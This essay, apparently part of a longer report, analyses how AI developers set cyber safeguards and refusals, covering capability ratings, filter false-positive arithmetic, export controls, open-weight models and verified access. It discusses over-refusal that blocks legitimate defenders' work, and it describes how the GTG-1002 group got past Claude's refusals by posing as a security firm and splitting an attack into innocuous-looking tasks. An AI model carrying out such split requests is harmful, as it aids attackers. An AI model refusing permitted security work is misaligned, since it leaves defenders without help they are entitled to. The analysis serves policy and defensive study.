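As recently as April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's older and much weaker network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish that network.

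The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network either, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show that a customer could break into a real company with the public version, but they do show what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed, which a developer needs to know when deciding how strong to make them.

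The security testing company Irregular found a less dramatic improvement in the same direction. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate in finding unknown flaws in real systems was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite.

The claim that models give attackers real help is therefore well supported, although most of the evidence concerns what models can do without safeguards. There is much less evidence on how much harm people have caused with commercial models.

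### What the text of a request can't reveal

The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but each small task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude had no access to the overall plan. A penetration tester could have sent many of the same requests.

This is strong evidence that a developer can't identify attackers from what they write. In the experiments, stating a purpose barely changed the models' answers, which suggests that models can't make much use of such statements anyway. Irregular's framework therefore leaves permission out of the decision.

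But Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because the attack was sustained, and then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Watching an account over days can therefore reveal things that a single request doesn't. The case supports that kind of monitoring at least as well as it supports refusing individual requests, because the requests got through. Anthropic responded by improving its filters and its methods for detecting large operations.

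### Capability ratings

If Anthropic and OpenAI accept the same argument, why do they refuse different things? Part of the answer is that they measure danger differently.

OpenAI can rate a model High or Critical in each area of risk it tracks. According to the framework text that METR quotes, a High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up a new route. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one, even if it never plans to release it.

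OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High. On 6 August, OpenAI decided it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra and paused any internal work with the model where that work didn't meet its new security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The UK institute later said its results supported that rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

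Google uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets them by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Anthropic specifies the safeguards required at each of its capability thresholds. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all covered cyberattacks in the framework versions that METR compared in December 2025, but none of their levels corresponds exactly to another company's, so a model that reaches OpenAI's Critical level might not reach Google's.

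These ratings don't fully explain everyday refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have different ratings, yet both refused every unverified request for a proof of concept in the November test by researchers at Columbia and UCLA. The rating seems to matter more for verified customers, since Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on Sol but, for most of its users, not on Astra.

### Two ways to measure added danger

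Anthropic sets its filters partly by comparing a model with whatever else is available. Anthropic applies the same principle in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which scores each one on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

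If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak gets the lowest rating and the other three don't count.

OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't compare a model with those other companies have released, so Astra would still meet it if equally capable models became available elsewhere. Anthropic's approach, which does make that comparison, is better at avoiding pointless refusals, but it could lead several companies to loosen their safeguards in turn, each citing what the others already allow.

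Anthropic also considers whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given kind of help. It bars everyone from ransomware and similar work because it thinks attackers would gain far more. It restricts vulnerability discovery less because it thinks defenders gain more when people find flaws and report them responsibly, and it cites the US government's long-standing support for disclosure. This reasoning probably explains why developers tend to be more permissive about finding flaws than about exploiting them, even though an attacker has to do both.

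### Broad and narrow releases

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have opposite plans for their best security models. OpenAI wanted to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. It planned to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations. Fouad Matin of OpenAI objected to anyone "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

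The contrast ended when OpenAI had a model that it considered Critical and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. In November, OpenAI again released a model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a few approved customers at first. By then Anthropic had widened access to Mythos to include verified individuals.

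The narrow releases seem to depend more on how new and capable a model is than on the company's philosophy. Google's recent moves also fit this explanation. It first emphasized a cheap, lightweight model for scanning code, but has since begun giving vetted defenders its much stronger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

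Money may also influence these decisions. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, and GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth security model of the year. A company that charges for access has a reason to loosen its rules and admit more customers. It could also benefit when its ordinary models refuse security work, because customers may then buy its security models. These motives don't show that the safety reasons are false, but they are a reason to want outside evidence.

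### The June export controls

The US government has also affected where at least one company sets its threshold. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to block foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

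The dispute began when Amazon warned the government that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic and a group of security experts answered that less powerful models had the same problem, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the export controls on Anthropic's response and said its conduct had created a lack of trust.

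Anthropic and the government disagreed partly about how to measure danger. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak added to tools people already had. The government was apparently more worried about what a model as strong as Fable could do once its safeguards failed. Anthropic published its draft jailbreak scale after the models returned, partly to help developers and governments discuss such cases in consistent terms.

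The controls directly affected refusals. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported, and widened its safety margin. It warned that Fable would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some of the false positives that users met that summer therefore resulted from changes Anthropic made to get the model back.

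Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the reversal showed the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That only partly explains the reversal, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. According to CyberScoop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

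In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's wider arrangements a de facto licensing system, and noted in October that the government had not released the framework behind them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much of a new model's caution comes from the company and how much from officials.

Government pressure can't be the original cause of the refusals, though, because Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and put cyber filters on Opus 4.7 in April, two months before the controls.

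### A worked example of a filter

An invented example shows why a developer can't block all attackers and no one else. Suppose a filter screens one million security requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious and 999,000 are legitimate. At a strict setting, the filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. At a lenient setting, it catches 70% and wrongly blocks 0.2%.

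| Result | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 | 700 |
| Malicious requests let through | 50 | 300 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Malicious share of all blocks | 4.5% | 25.9% |

Malicious requests are so rare that most blocked requests are legitimate at either setting. If a security team finds that nearly all of its blocks were mistakes, that does not show that the filter works badly.

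The strict setting stops 250 more malicious requests and blocks 17,982 more legitimate ones, or about 72 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. If every wrongful block delays someone's work by 20 minutes, defenders lose about 24 hours of work for each extra malicious request stopped. That loss is justified if the request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if it came from a bored teenager who would soon have given up.

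The result depends heavily on what share of requests are malicious. If the share were 1%, the strict setting would block about 7 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it caught. At 0.01%, it would block about 720. Anthropic doesn't give the malicious share when it explains Fable's filters, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real system.

The strict setting looks better when attackers are persistent. If an attacker rewords a request ten times and the filter judges each version independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 97% at the lenient setting and 40% at the strict one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account before the tenth, but the lenient filter would still do little to stop a determined attacker.

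Verifying users also reduces the number of legitimate requests that the strict setting blocks. If verified users skip the filter, account for 80% of the legitimate requests and include no attackers, the strict setting blocks only about 3,600 more legitimate requests than the lenient one. That is about 14 for each additional malicious request blocked, down from 72. Whether the extra refusals are justified therefore depends partly on how many honest users can get verified.

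The example also counts every blocked malicious request as a prevented attack. If nine out of ten blocked attackers get the same help from another model, the filter blocks about 720 legitimate requests, rather than 72, for each attack it prevents.

### Open-weight models and the head start

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that attackers will do just that. In a July 2026 post on his blog Schneier on Security, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he calls all attempts at control futile, including limits on who may use a model and which questions it answers. He writes that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability-finding results with a smaller, cheaper model and better software around it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rivalled the American ones, and nobody could impose guardrails on people who ran it themselves. He argues that any American lead now amounts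 to only a few months.

The best reply is that a few months can matter. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured closed models' lead over open-weight ones in the same month. GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model the institute had tested, matched closed models released four months earlier on short security tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

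The AI Security Institute's figures also support part of Schneier's case. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it is shrinking. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models tested. Safeguards largely did not interfere with the institute's tests of the open-weight models. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, later found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

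The December results show that even a short lead can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at the hardened network, but Astra succeeded in every completed run after its release in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one as capable as Astra should appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because the institute warned that its figures can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

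Schneier is therefore right that refusals won't keep these abilities from attackers for long, but "futile" is too strong, because a delay has value if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. His better point is that refusals can waste the delay by slowing defenders down. He also warns that newer models will attack software that older models wrote, so defenders will always need the strongest models available.

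Governments might try to lengthen the delay by also controlling open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work only at certain points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

The claim that refusals prevent more harm than they cause is therefore the weakest of the four premises, at least as a general claim. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks refusals have prevented. The claim is most plausible for using the newest models to attack hardened systems, where attackers have no equal substitute and few honest users need the help. It is much less plausible for analyzing malware, explaining a flaw or confirming a known one, because open-weight models already do much of this work and defenders need it every day.

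### Who should control the safeguards

Cisco Talos wants security teams to have "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organization using an AI system has the final say over what the system may do. It accepts safeguards but wants the organization to set them. A developer could then no longer suddenly disrupt a security team's work by changing a policy or retuning a model.

Cisco Talos describes four ways to get there:

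| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on one's own hardware | No outside company can refuse | Hardware is scarce and expensive, and few teams have the skills |
| Run a chosen model on rented infrastructure | Someone else maintains the machines | Capacity without the provider's filters is often hard to get |
| Keep a commercial model and send refused requests to one's own model | Low initial cost | The two models may interpret a request differently |
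| Share a model with other organizations in the same industry | Members set the rules together | They have to agree on the rules, and may all need the model at once |

Developers reply that they can't hand control to "the organization" without knowing who that is. The group GTG-1002 claimed to be a security company, and it would have switched off Claude's safeguards if any customer could do so by claiming to have its own. As a compromise, developers offer verified access. They loosen the safeguards for customers they have checked, but keep the power to refuse particular requests or withdraw access.

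Cisco Talos's advice is sensible for security teams but would be a poor rule for developers. Hugging Face's experience shows that a hospital would be wise to keep a fallback model that no outside company can switch off, and it can do this without any change in Anthropic's policy. The fallback will usually be weaker, though Cisco Talos wrote in August that open-weight models had closed most of the reasoning gap with the leading closed ones. Open-weight models are good enough for reading logs, which GLM 5.2 did well, but they might not be good enough to find the flaws that Astra can find. The UK institute has published no result for an open-weight model on its hardened network.

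Cisco Talos also says that after developers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they ran themselves. This suggests that bans don't stop such groups. But if those models were weaker, the bans still reduced the help the groups could get from AI.

### Large firms and lone maintainers

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, the programmer Andrew O'Shei (2026) worries that verification leaves out open-source maintainers. He accepts that releasing such a model to everyone would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review code. But he points out that big companies build on open-source projects that have no corporate security budget. Maintainers of these projects have to handle the bug reports that companies produce with the new model and, eventually, attacks from people with similar tools, without having the model themselves.

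A partial reply is that people who could never get the model can still benefit from the fixes it leads to. Shao reports that, according to OpenAI, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Once the maintainers of Firefox and Linux fix these flaws, everyone who installs the updates benefits. But this doesn't help the maintainer of a small image-decoding library that no large company has chosen to examine.

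Both companies admit individuals to their defensive tiers. In November, OpenAI said it was extending early tests of Astra for defensive work to more organizations and individual researchers. But the offensive tiers are still closed to individuals, however skilled they are.

O'Shei's objection therefore largely stands, although it concerns how developers run verification more than whether they should verify. Verification restores access with tolerable inconvenience for an established testing firm that applies before it needs the help. It works less well for people without an organization, and worse still for a company that is already under attack and has to wait days for an answer. Even approved users can still be interrupted, as happened with Claude in the Stanford and Berkeley experiment.

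### Who counts as a security professional

Some critics go further and question whether companies should make this decision at all. Most places don't require a licence to look for software flaws, and many good researchers have no certificate or employer to vouch for them. When Anthropic or OpenAI turns down an applicant, it is in effect deciding who may do this work with the best tools. Matin's remark about winners and losers could apply to OpenAI's own programme, which also must accept some applicants and reject others.

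Developers can answer that somebody has to decide, and that they will get much of the blame if a customer misuses the model. The obvious alternative is to let the government decide, but the June export controls are a discouraging example. Officials sorted people by nationality, which doesn't show whether someone is a competent or honest tester, and the order cut off American defenders along with everyone else. Schneier wants defenders to have the best models, and he mainly asks the US government to promise not to ban those models.

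It may be better to give the profession more say in who gets access. Anthropic already accepts industry credentials from testing firms, so outside bodies do some of the judging. An open-source foundation could vouch for its maintainers in the same way. Cisco Talos's idea of a model shared by an industry goes further, since the industry's members would decide who may use it, though Talos admits that they might struggle to agree.

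Professional bodies can be slow and can favour established members, so they wouldn't necessarily be fairer than Anthropic to a self-taught researcher. However, they could hear appeals against the companies' decisions on access, which are currently final. This independent review would leave the companies' rules in place but let a maintainer challenge a wrongful refusal.
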